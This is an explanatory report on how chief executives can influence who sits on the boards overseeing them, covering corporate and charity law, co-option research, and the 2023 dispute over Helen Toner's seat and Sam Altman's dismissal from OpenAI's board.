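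A charity has no stockholders, and outsiders who think its directors have betrayed its purpose depend mainly on a state attorney general. Private people can ask for "relator status", permission to sue in the attorney general's place. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, applied for it in California. The attorney general turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

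Musk was also suing OpenAI in his own name. In April 2026, he asked a federal court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Both men were still leading the company in November.

OpenAI's two-level structure widens the gap. Microsoft and the other investors own stock in OpenAI Group, so they can contest a seat on its board. They are not members of the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses that board, and section 225 gives them no way to contest the Foundation's seats. Only the Foundation's own directors clearly can. If they all agree with the chief executive, only an attorney general is likely to object. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring have agreements with it that add to their ordinary powers.

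Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), who study nonprofit law, found that OpenAI had designed its original structure to put the charity's purposes first, but saw a continuing need for board oversight. An attorney general has many other charities to watch and usually learns about a boardroom dispute after it has happened.

### When the chief executive already has the votes

Some chief executives don't need to win over the board because they have enough votes to elect it. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, which develops AI models, but controls about 60% of the votes because his shares carry extra votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Such a board is captured from the start, though investors know this when they buy shares.

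Holding a majority of the votes does not always protect a chief executive from dismissal. The board of Allegro, a software company, dismissed Eldon Klaassen as chief executive even though he held a majority. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013) explains that he sued for a ruling that he still had the job, arguing that he had used his votes to remove two directors and fill three seats. In a November 2013 ruling on the dispute, quoted by Seitz, the court wrote that a loyal board may even "dilute a large or controlling stockholder".

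Under the 2026 prospectus of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI, only Class B stockholders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds 93.6% of them. With his other shares, he has 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026), which cites the filing. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of pension fund overseers objected that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself.

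According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the clause "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's limits do not apply to it. To bring a derivative suit, a stockholder would need roughly 3% of the company, worth about $52 billion at its expected valuation, according to TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026). SpaceX's bylaws send most other disputes to arbitration or to a Texas business court that opened in 2024. Corporate law scholar Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit".

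Investors disagree about whether such control does harm. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large stockholders, wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a listing unless each class of stock votes to keep them. It complained in a letter, CII (2026), that SpaceX's extra votes have no time limit, and argued that unequal voting rights tend to entrench managers and reduce value over the longer term.

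Yet among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with unequal voting rights outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, takes these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Three years is too short to test the council's claim, and stock returns reveal little about whether anyone could stop an unsafe product. A special share called Class F gives Anthropic's founders their majority of the general vote, which does not cover the trust's seats.

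### Which moves would survive a challenge?

The same move can be safe on one kind of board and risky on another.

| Move | Stock company | Self-perpetuating charity |
|---|---|---|
| Directors vote out a colleague | Unlawful | Lawful if they are also the members |
| Press a critic to resign | Lawful in itself | Lawful in itself |
| Fill a vacancy with an ally | Lawful, but stockholders vote later | Lawful, with no outside vote later |
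| Leave a seat empty | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Give powers to a committee of allies | Lawful within statutory limits | Lawful within statutory limits |
| Enlarge the board | Lawful in quiet times, suspect during a contest | Probably lawful if the bylaws allow it |
| Deceive a colleague to get a quorum | Open to challenge | Probably open to challenge |
| Add friendly voters | Suspect during a contest, though UIP's board succeeded | Depends on the membership rules |

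Directors must still act loyally, and a court could undo even a routine appointment if someone proved that its only purpose was to protect the chief executive's job. That would be hard to prove, because directors can nearly always point to a vacancy that needed filling or a candidate with useful experience. UIP's board won even though some of its motives were doubtful.

A challenge would also take time. The judge in *Nazarian v. Sassouni* (Cook, 2025) remarked that the case was not difficult, and he decided it in July of the year it began. The judge in *Ghatty v. Mudili* (Will, 2025) decided a dispute over a company's officers in October of the year it began. Another case from 2025 lasted until March 2026, when the court found that the man claiming control of a company had relied on fabricated records, according to Mondaq's *A Product of Mutual Deceit*. Marion Coster waited five years for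 a final answer. A majority of a charity's members can replace a director in an afternoon, and unless a court restrains the new board, it can keep making appointments and approving products while the case is heard.

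## What happens in ordinary companies when chief executives help choose their directors?

The law leaves chief executives much room to influence appointments, so it matters how the directors they help choose behave. Most of the evidence comes from listed American companies, where economists can compare thousands of boards. On average, directors who joined under the current chief executive seem to supervise less strictly, although economists disagree about whether this harms the company.

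### Why a board might accept weaker supervision

A board may willingly give up some of its independence. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of new directors as a negotiation, open or tacit, between the sitting directors and the chief executive.

At first, nobody knows how able the chief executive is, so the directors revise their estimate as the company's results come in. If the results are good, the chief executive looks better than any likely successor, and the directors want the chief executive to stay. The chief executive, who would prefer less scrutiny, can then press for sympathetic candidates when a board seat opens, but has little bargaining power after bad results. Sympathetic directors dislike supervising more than other directors do, so they do less of it and are slower to notice if the chief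 executive is worse than everyone thought.

An invented example shows why the directors might agree. Suppose an able chief executive is worth $100 million to the company, a poor one $20 million and a typical replacement $60 million. Suppose also that the board can check which kind it has, and that the check is free and always right.

A new chief executive has a 50% chance of being able, so their expected value is $60 million, the same as a replacement's. Checking adds $20 million, raising the total to $80 million, because the board can replace a poor chief executive, so the board has no reason to stop. After several good years, the chance that the chief executive is able is 90%. Even without a check, they are now worth $92 million on average, $32 million more than a replacement, and checking adds only $4 million. If they threaten to leave unless the board stops checking, the board does better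 to agree. Real checks are costly and imperfect, so the board loses even less by giving them up.

A weak board may result from a chief executive's success, which complicates any comparison between companies. In a 2001 survey of the research, Hermalin and Weisbach reported that the make-up of boards was unrelated to corporate performance but was related to particular decisions, such as replacing the chief executive and setting executive pay.

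Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested the bargaining account on 87,734 annual observations of listed companies between 1918 and 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. Boards did become less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after strong performance. But the independent share of the board fell by only 0.14 percentage points a year, so a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with one who has ties to the company. Boards that started out independent were usually relatively independent 30 years later.

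Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. This rough test does not detect friendship or gratitude, so it may miss much of what a chief executive gains by bargaining.

Their evidence on chief executives who died suddenly in office fits the model less well. In the model, a chief executive is powerful because no available successor looks as good, so investors should regret losing a powerful one most. Yet stock returns on news of the death were about 3% higher when the chief executive had served a long time, founded the company or also chaired its board. Investors apparently thought some of these people had held on to their jobs too long.

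### When the chief executive helps draw up the shortlist

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack studied 766 appointments of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. They found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, and that investors reacted less favourably to independent directors the chief executive had helped select.

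Chief executives did not join these committees at random, so a domineering one might both insist on a seat and deter independent-minded candidates. Shivdasani and Yermack also did not test whether boards chosen this way were slower to dismiss chief executives or paid them more.

### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

Coles and colleagues tested this using their measure of co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If four of nine directors joined after that point, co-option is 4/9, or about 0.44. This was also the median in their sample from the S&P 1500, a group of large, medium and small listed American companies. A second version weights directors by their years of service, on the assumption that influence grows with time. If the four newer directors have served 10 years between them and the other five have served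 40, weighted co-option is 10/50, or 0.2.

Companies with high co-option may differ from others in many ways, so Coles and colleagues mainly compared each company with itself over time. They also used a change that companies had not chosen, the rules enacted by the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2002 that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors, which raised co-option because the new directors joined under the sitting chief executive.

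The table shows what happened when co-option rose by 0.32 (one standard deviation in the sample), or about three more co-opted directors on a board of nine.

| Outcome | Change when co-option rises by 0.32 | Result of the 2002 test |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor stock returns and dismissal | Weakens by almost two thirds | Same direction, less certain |
| Chief executive's pay | Rises by 7%, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, clear |
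| Investment in physical assets | Rises by 3% | Same direction, too uncertain to rely on |

On a fully co-opted board, poor returns barely affected whether the chief executive was dismissed. The higher pay did not compensate chief executives for taking more risk, since their wealth was no more closely tied to the stock price. The investment result is the weakest of the three. It disappeared when Coles and colleagues controlled for industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time.

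The dismissal result has a weakness too. Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced, though some of those chief executives must have left for other reasons. Among companies whose stock had matched the market, such departures were more common when co-option was high, perhaps partly because co-option builds up until a chief executive leaves. The finding that poor returns mattered less on co-opted boards therefore doesn't mean that their chief executives had safer jobs overall.

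Coles and colleagues found that directors' formal independence explained little once they accounted for co-option. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive were associated with weaker supervision, much like other co-opted directors. Independent directors who were already on the board, about a third of the average board, were associated with lower chief executive pay and a stronger link between poor returns and dismissal. Many of them had presumably hired the chief executive.

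Making appointments may also help a chief executive get away with fraud. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely, and less likely to be detected, when chief executives had ties to top executives and directors they had appointed. These ties also made chief executives less likely to lose their jobs once the fraud was discovered. Connections through education or past employment had no significant effect, so owing the chief executive a job seems to matter more than sharing a background with them. Researchers cannot count undetected fraud directly, so estimates of how much these ties conceal depend on statistical assumptions.

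More recent work has linked co-option to other harms. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, report that co-opted boards adopt more defences against takeovers, which would otherwise let outsiders replace poor managers. They also associate co-opted directors with higher executive pay and worse financial performance, but find that good governance and more diverse boards and management reduce the harm.

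### The case for a friendly board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that stockholders can gain from a less independent board. Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive, and they need information from the chief executive to do both. A chief executive who tells the board about a failing project will get better advice, but also gives the directors grounds to intervene. Strict directors are more likely to intervene, which gives the chief executive a reason to withhold information. Friendly directors may hear more and advise better, and their advice can be worth more to stockholders than the lost supervision.

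This depends on what the friendly directors do with the information. If they would never overrule the chief executive, candour can improve only the decisions the chief executive is willing to change. The argument is strongest when the chief executive and the stockholders want roughly the same things and the main danger is an honest mistake.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option, particularly among independent directors, to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that chief executives take more risks when a failed project is less likely to cost them their job. On this view, the weak link between performance and dismissal is useful protection, while Coles and colleagues treat it as a sign of poor supervision. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes both interpretations, but the weak link alone is not enough to determine which is right.

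Coles and colleagues had some preliminary evidence for the favourable view. Among companies that seemed to rely heavily on firm-specific skills, judged partly by their research spending, higher co-option was associated with higher market value relative to assets. They did not publish the detailed results because they wanted a sounder basis for the analysis first. AI developers spend heavily on research, so this possible benefit could apply to them.

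### Why independence rules did not end the effect

The exchanges' new rules also required independent nominating committees. In Coles and colleagues' data, the share of companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or that had no such committee, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Their results on co-option held when they accounted for this kind of involvement.

A director can qualify as independent regardless of who suggested them, because the usual tests concern jobs at the company and business or family ties. As chief executives stayed longer, the independent share of the average board in the sample remained at about 69%, but directors who had joined under the chief executive gradually replaced those who had joined earlier.

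Chief executives still suggest candidates to the committees they can no longer join. A 2003 rule requires American listed companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) examined 20,746 directors appointed during the 2010s and found these disclosures for only 5,330. Of those, search firms had recommended 44%, independent directors 30%, and chief executives or other executives about 20%. The paper also found some evidence that companies underreport the chief executive's role.

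Hiring a search firm does not always make the choice of directors more independent of the chief executive. About a quarter of the directors search firms recommended already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

Ferri and colleagues considered whether chief executives simply know better candidates. The directors whom chief executives recommended had no more executive or board experience than those whom independent directors recommended, and investors did not respond more favorably to their appointments. Once on the board, they faced more opposition in stockholder votes, though they had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards before. This suggests that the source of the recommendation affected how they behaved. The evidence does not establish the cause, because most companies disclosed nothing and outsiders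 did not see the candidates whom boards rejected.

A chief executive with bargaining power may also obtain the same freedom by becoming chair of the board. Hermalin and Weisbach had argued that reforms would change little if they did not change the bargaining itself. Graham and colleagues found that after 2002, boards no longer became less independent over a chief executive's tenure, but long-serving chief executives became more likely to chair the board. A chair usually sets the agenda, so a chief executive who gains the post can limit what even an independent board discusses.

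Even independent directors with no loyalty to the chief executive may delay forcing one out because they expect it to damage their own reputations. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (2025) shows that directors involved in forced departures at S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2017 suffered a loss of reputation.

The reforms had some effect. Bates, Becher and Wilson (2025), in *Under Pressure*, found that the likelihood of a director leaving after poor stock performance rose from 15% in the mid-2000s to 26% by the late 2010s, and they attribute part of the rise to independent nominating committees. Directors have therefore become more answerable for stock returns, but this is less helpful for a board whose main job is to protect a mission that may conflict with those returns.

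### What carries over to AI developers

There are too few leading AI developers to study their boards statistically. An average across thousands of companies can suggest what to look for at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it cannot give the probability that either board is captured.

The co-option measure also works badly at a company whose founder still runs it, because almost every director joined after the chief executive took office. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but each director it elects would count as co-opted because co-founder Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start. The recommendation data that Ferri and colleagues sought would be more useful for such boards.

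Adams and colleagues, whose survey covers only corporate boards, noted that research on nonprofit boards was less developed, partly because data were hard to obtain. A chief executive's influence over appointments may well do more damage on a nonprofit board that chooses its own members, because no stockholders can correct it, but studies of listed companies cannot confirm this.

The bargaining model seems to fit AI developers well in one respect. In the model, a board concedes most when its chief executive is very hard to replace, and one who can raise billions of dollars and keep scarce researchers from leaving looks very hard to replace. But the concession makes sense only because the model includes nothing except the company's value. In the earlier example, suppose that a poor chief executive would also cause $400 million of harm to the public, while a replacement would cause none. Without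 checks, the successful chief executive with a 90% chance of being able is then worth $52 million on average, less than the $60 million replacement. With checks, the average is $96 million. A board that counted harm to outsiders would therefore rather lose this chief executive than stop checking.

Some evidence suggests that co-option affects outsiders as well as stockholders. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links higher co-option at American companies to weaker social and environmental performance, and independent directors appointed before the chief executive to stronger performance. The risks of advanced AI are very different from those that social and environmental scores usually reflect, so we can infer little about AI safety from the size of the effect. The direction is still relevant because AI safety and social and environmental performance both concern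 harms that may never show up in a company's profits.

The argument for a friendly board may be stronger at an AI developer than at most companies, because directors depend on management for safety test results and cannot easily repeat the tests. If a strict board led executives to soften bad results, it could end up knowing less than a friendly one. But hearing about a failed test does not protect the public if the director lets the release go ahead anyway. A board that relies on friendliness to get information still needs enough directors who would act on it against the chief executive's wishes, and Coles and colleagues' results suggest that these are more often directors appointed before the chief executive took office.

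## Did Sam Altman try to change the majority on OpenAI's board in 2023?

Sam Altman very probably tried to push one director, Helen Toner, off OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2023. It is much less certain that he did so to gain lasting control of the board. He has not publicly said that this was his aim, and the argument that it was depends on counting the directors' votes and guessing how Altman had counted them.

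Most of the first-hand evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. Some of the exhibits are messages from the time, which are hard to dispute. But the witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and most had something at stake. Altman was a defendant. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had lost their seats in the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Press reports from 2023 relied mostly on unnamed sources.

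### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had nine members. Three of them worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. Three others were outsiders who stayed on the board until November: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

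The remaining three left within about seven months, and the board replaced none of them. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the dates from tax filings and archived web pages. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, resigned in March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president.

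The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that five of the nine original directors were loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. Those five must be Altman himself, Brockman and the three who left. Sutskever's loyalty is the hardest to determine, so the table shows the count with his vote on each side.

| Stage in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Altman's side with Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner with Sutskever |
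|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Hoffman leaves | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Zilis leaves | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hurd leaves | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With Sutskever's support, Altman's side would have had a majority until July and could have filled the empty seats. Loeber thought the November dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. But four votes were already enough on a board of seven, so from late March the four directors who eventually dismissed Altman could have done so once they found out that they agreed.

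"Loyal" is a rough label. Zilis testified that she and the rest of the board had been extremely concerned when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She also disliked a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Yet she considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message after his dismissal.

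Hoffman's departure is just as hard to explain simply. In October 2022, Altman called him "generally a good board member" in texts with Sutskever and Brockman, although Hoffman had co-founded a competing AI company. A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline claims that Altman forced Hoffman out, citing a report by the news site Semafor. If that is right, Altman helped to remove someone who would probably have voted with him.

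OpenAI had presumably amended its 2016 bylaws to let the board grow to nine members, so the rule for removing directors may also have changed by 2023. But a majority of the directors could probably still remove a colleague, and their actions in November 2023 were consistent with that.

### Months without new directors

The directors spent much of 2023 discussing whom to add to the board. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), which excerpts the depositions, reports that they considered four people who worked on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial startup background. She agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock over adding a safety expert.

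This account comes from one side of a disagreement in which each side rejected the other's candidates. OpenAI had just launched one of the most popular products in the world and taken a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, so Altman had ordinary reasons to want business experience on the board.

Some of the candidates Altman suggested were people he knew well, including the technology executive Bret Taylor, whom D'Angelo interviewed. McCauley testified that, as far as she could remember, Taylor himself raised the problem that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. Altman also expected Hurd to return to the board, according to Toner, and meanwhile proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not make the donation.

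By then, Altman had tried to remove a director. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, makes Poe, an app that lets people use chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had recently discussed conflicts in detail and had decided to object only to directors closely involved with a company that trained its own competing models, which Quora did not do.

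When Toner pointed this out, Brockman wrote back with another reason: D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was making communication inside OpenAI difficult. Toner then persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo before asking him to leave. She later learned that Altman had not really tried to solve it, and had at most complained to D'Angelo that Poe used models from Anthropic. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively.

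The complaint itself was reasonable. Loeber, writing the day after Altman's dismissal, also thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on Poe. Altman did not press the complaint very hard, though. The board had seven members in April, so he, Brockman, Hurd and Sutskever could have removed D'Angelo without anyone else's vote. Instead, Altman asked the whole board for its views and gave up after a phone call, which suggests he either doubted he had those four votes or did not want to force the matter.

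### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI. One passage compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similar. *Decoding Intentions* said this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The paper also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", which are ways to get around a chatbot's safety restrictions.

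Altman asked to speak to Toner. She testified that he was worried about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. An unnamed source told The New Yorker that she later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might read the paper.

Many companies would object if a director publicly praised a competitor at their expense. Sutskever objected to the article, although he voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later. He testified that publishing it as an OpenAI director was "not far from obviously inappropriate".

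Altman then talked to other directors about replacing Toner. In the most specific account, by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal as summarised by Zvi, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the article, but McCauley hadn't said that. The Decoder relays an earlier New Yorker report in which an unnamed source said several directors compared notes and found that Altman had wrongly said some of them supported Toner's removal.

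McCauley has since backed the main point under oath. In her deposition, a lawyer asked whether Altman was dismissed partly because he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave, and she answered yes. But McCauley was not part of the conversation between Altman and Sutskever. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman but did not remember the specifics.

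Toner went further in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

Altman's side disputes the claim that he deceived the board more than the claim that he tried to remove a director. In 2023, a person familiar with Altman's views told The New Yorker that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. He saw the discussions as "very normal and healthy boardroom debate", according to The Decoder. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board, as Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.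 Asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

This may have been a misunderstanding, since someone who hears a colleague criticise an article might honestly conclude that the colleague wants its author to resign, and then repeat the conclusion as if the colleague had said it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described something more habitual, testifying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her complaint was about how he managed executives, so it supports McCauley's account only indirectly.

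### Gwern's argument

In a passage that Willison quoted on 22 November 2023, days after the dismissal, the essayist Gwern argued that the article was a pretext for expelling Toner. Gwern reasoned that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one sympathetic director and then others, until he had a "full, perpetual board majority". Gwern thought that Altman, an experienced investor and chief executive, must have known this.

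The arithmetic is correct for an evenly split board of six. Whether it applies to OpenAI's board depends on who would have voted to remove Toner, what Sutskever would have done next, and whom the board would have appointed.

Altman needed four votes to remove Toner. He had his own and probably Brockman's, since Brockman had supported him against D'Angelo in April. Sutskever testified that "at least at one point" he had expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave, which would make three. The fourth vote had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley, and Altman had tried to get rid of D'Angelo six months earlier.

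This is why the disputed remark about McCauley is important. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner to go, he would have thought a majority for removing her already existed, and he might have seen little point in resisting. If Toner had heard the same thing, she might have resigned, and Altman would have needed no votes. It is only an inference that Altman intended this effect, but if he said what Hagey reported, he named one of the two directors whose votes he lacked.

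McCauley's support was not real, so without a resignation Altman was at least one vote short.

If Altman was counting on Sutskever, he was wrong about him too. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He thought a series of departures had made the removal possible. The result of Toner leaving would therefore have depended on which side Sutskever took.

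| If Sutskever sided with | Before Toner left | After Toner left | Who could fill her seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 3–3 | 3–2 | Altman's side |
| Altman's opponents | 2–4 | 2–3 | The opponents |

In the second case, removing Toner would have gained Altman nothing. The three directors left on the other side could have appointed her successor and then dismissed Altman.

Sutskever might have ended up somewhere between the two. The other directors did not know his views until he approached them, which helps to explain why four directors who had the votes to appoint a safety expert after July did not do so. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that the process that led to the dismissal started with Sutskever's conversation with the other directors. If Toner had left before that conversation, Sutskever might well have kept quiet and gone along with Altman's choice of replacement.

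Gwern allowed for some of this by referring to the votes Altman "thought he" had. But Gwern also inferred that Sutskever was part of Altman's faction until 15 November, when Sutskever saw executives discussing in a Slack channel how to distance the company from effective altruism, which some of them associated with Toner. Sutskever's testimony contradicts this. He had lost confidence in Altman long before then, so a last-minute discovery isn't needed to explain his vote.

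The last part of the argument is that the board would have appointed Altman's allies. He preferred candidates with startup experience, had proposed a longtime friend and wanted Hurd back, so he would probably have suggested someone sympathetic. But technology executives are not automatically loyal to one another. D'Angelo was one, and he voted to dismiss Altman. Altman would also have needed Sutskever's vote to appoint anyone, and Sutskever could have insisted on a safety expert in exchange. Even with an ally in Toner's seat, Altman's side would have lacked a majority without Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone.

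The strongest argument against a long-term plan is that Altman had a majority in early 2023 and didn't use it to elect more loyal directors. Zvi, who believes that the board was right to dismiss Altman, makes this point and calls it an "epic level of incompetence" that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. One would also expect this if Altman had no such plan, at least until Hurd's departure left the board evenly split.

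### How four directors removed two

Sutskever told D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever sent the three a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he worried that it might leak. He did not tell Altman, and testified that if Altman had become aware of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

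In court, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). He also sent the three directors a similar memo criticising Brockman. Most of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had checked her information with the other people it concerned, he repeatedly said he had not. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the board's process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

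On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They told Altman by video call the next day. They also removed him and Brockman, its chairman, from the board.

Removing Altman or Brockman from the board took four of six votes, the same number Altman would have needed to remove Toner. If the 2016 rules still applied, the other four directors could remove both men without a meeting by signing as the nonprofit's members. Dismissing Altman as chief executive was a board decision, which required either a meeting or every director's signature. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the remaining four directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive with their signatures alone. Loeber instead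 describes two separate meetings on 17 November, so the order of events is unclear.

Altman's opponents had therefore done what Gwern suspected Altman of planning. They had used a narrow majority to remove directors from the other side, and they now held every seat on the board. Sutskever's testimony is direct evidence that one of them had waited for the balance of the board to become favourable. Toner, whose vote the four needed for their majority, was voting on a chief executive who had been trying to remove her. None of this was board capture, though, because the directors were supervising Altman.

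The directors gave very little explanation at the time. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and he testified that they refused to tell him more. Two days later, they added that his behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Toner and McCauley later gave much fuller reasons. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and doubts about whether directors could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. In her deposition, she agreed with a lawyer that each of the following had contributed to the decision:

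- Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board
- his statement that a joint safety board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to tell directors that a version of GPT-4 had gone on trial in India without that board's review
- his failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release
- his account of what McCauley had said about Toner
- his statement that OpenAI's legal department considered a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary

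Two of the six concern who sat on the board, and the other four concern what directors knew about products. Those four would have been serious even if Altman had never mentioned Toner's seat.

Toner also objected that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. According to Lopatto and Field, Altman testified that he had held the position temporarily, because an executive with OpenAI equity would have faced adverse tax consequences for holding it, and that he never received any money from the fund.

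The dispute over Toner's paper was not the whole reason for the dismissal, and may not have been the main one. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman when he tried to push her out. Two people familiar with the discussions told Time in 2023 that the episode did not trigger the decision but was one of several that convinced the four directors they could not trust him. Murati, whose information had helped persuade them, wanted Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

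### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that Altman tried to remove Toner is strong. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave, Toner and McCauley testified about the attempt or its effects, and even Altman's side concedes that he handled it badly. These witnesses did not all have the same interests. Sutskever in particular had little to gain by helping Toner's case, since he disapproved of her article and still had a stake in the company.

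The evidence that Altman misled Sutskever about McCauley's views is good but not conclusive. McCauley's sworn answer and several anonymous accounts support the claim, and the behaviour resembles what Murati described. But Sutskever did not recall the details of his conversation with Altman, and some of the anonymous accounts may have come from the same few people.

It is harder to show that Altman planned to secure a lasting majority. The suspicion has some basis, because within about seven months he tried to remove two of the three outside directors while favouring candidates from his own circles for the empty seats. After Hurd left, anyone in his position would also have noticed that a single departure could break the tie. But in reporters' accounts of the case, no message or testimony shows Altman linking Toner's seat to later appointments. He had also passed up a better chance to fill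 seats when he had more allies, and he let the complaint against D'Angelo drop.

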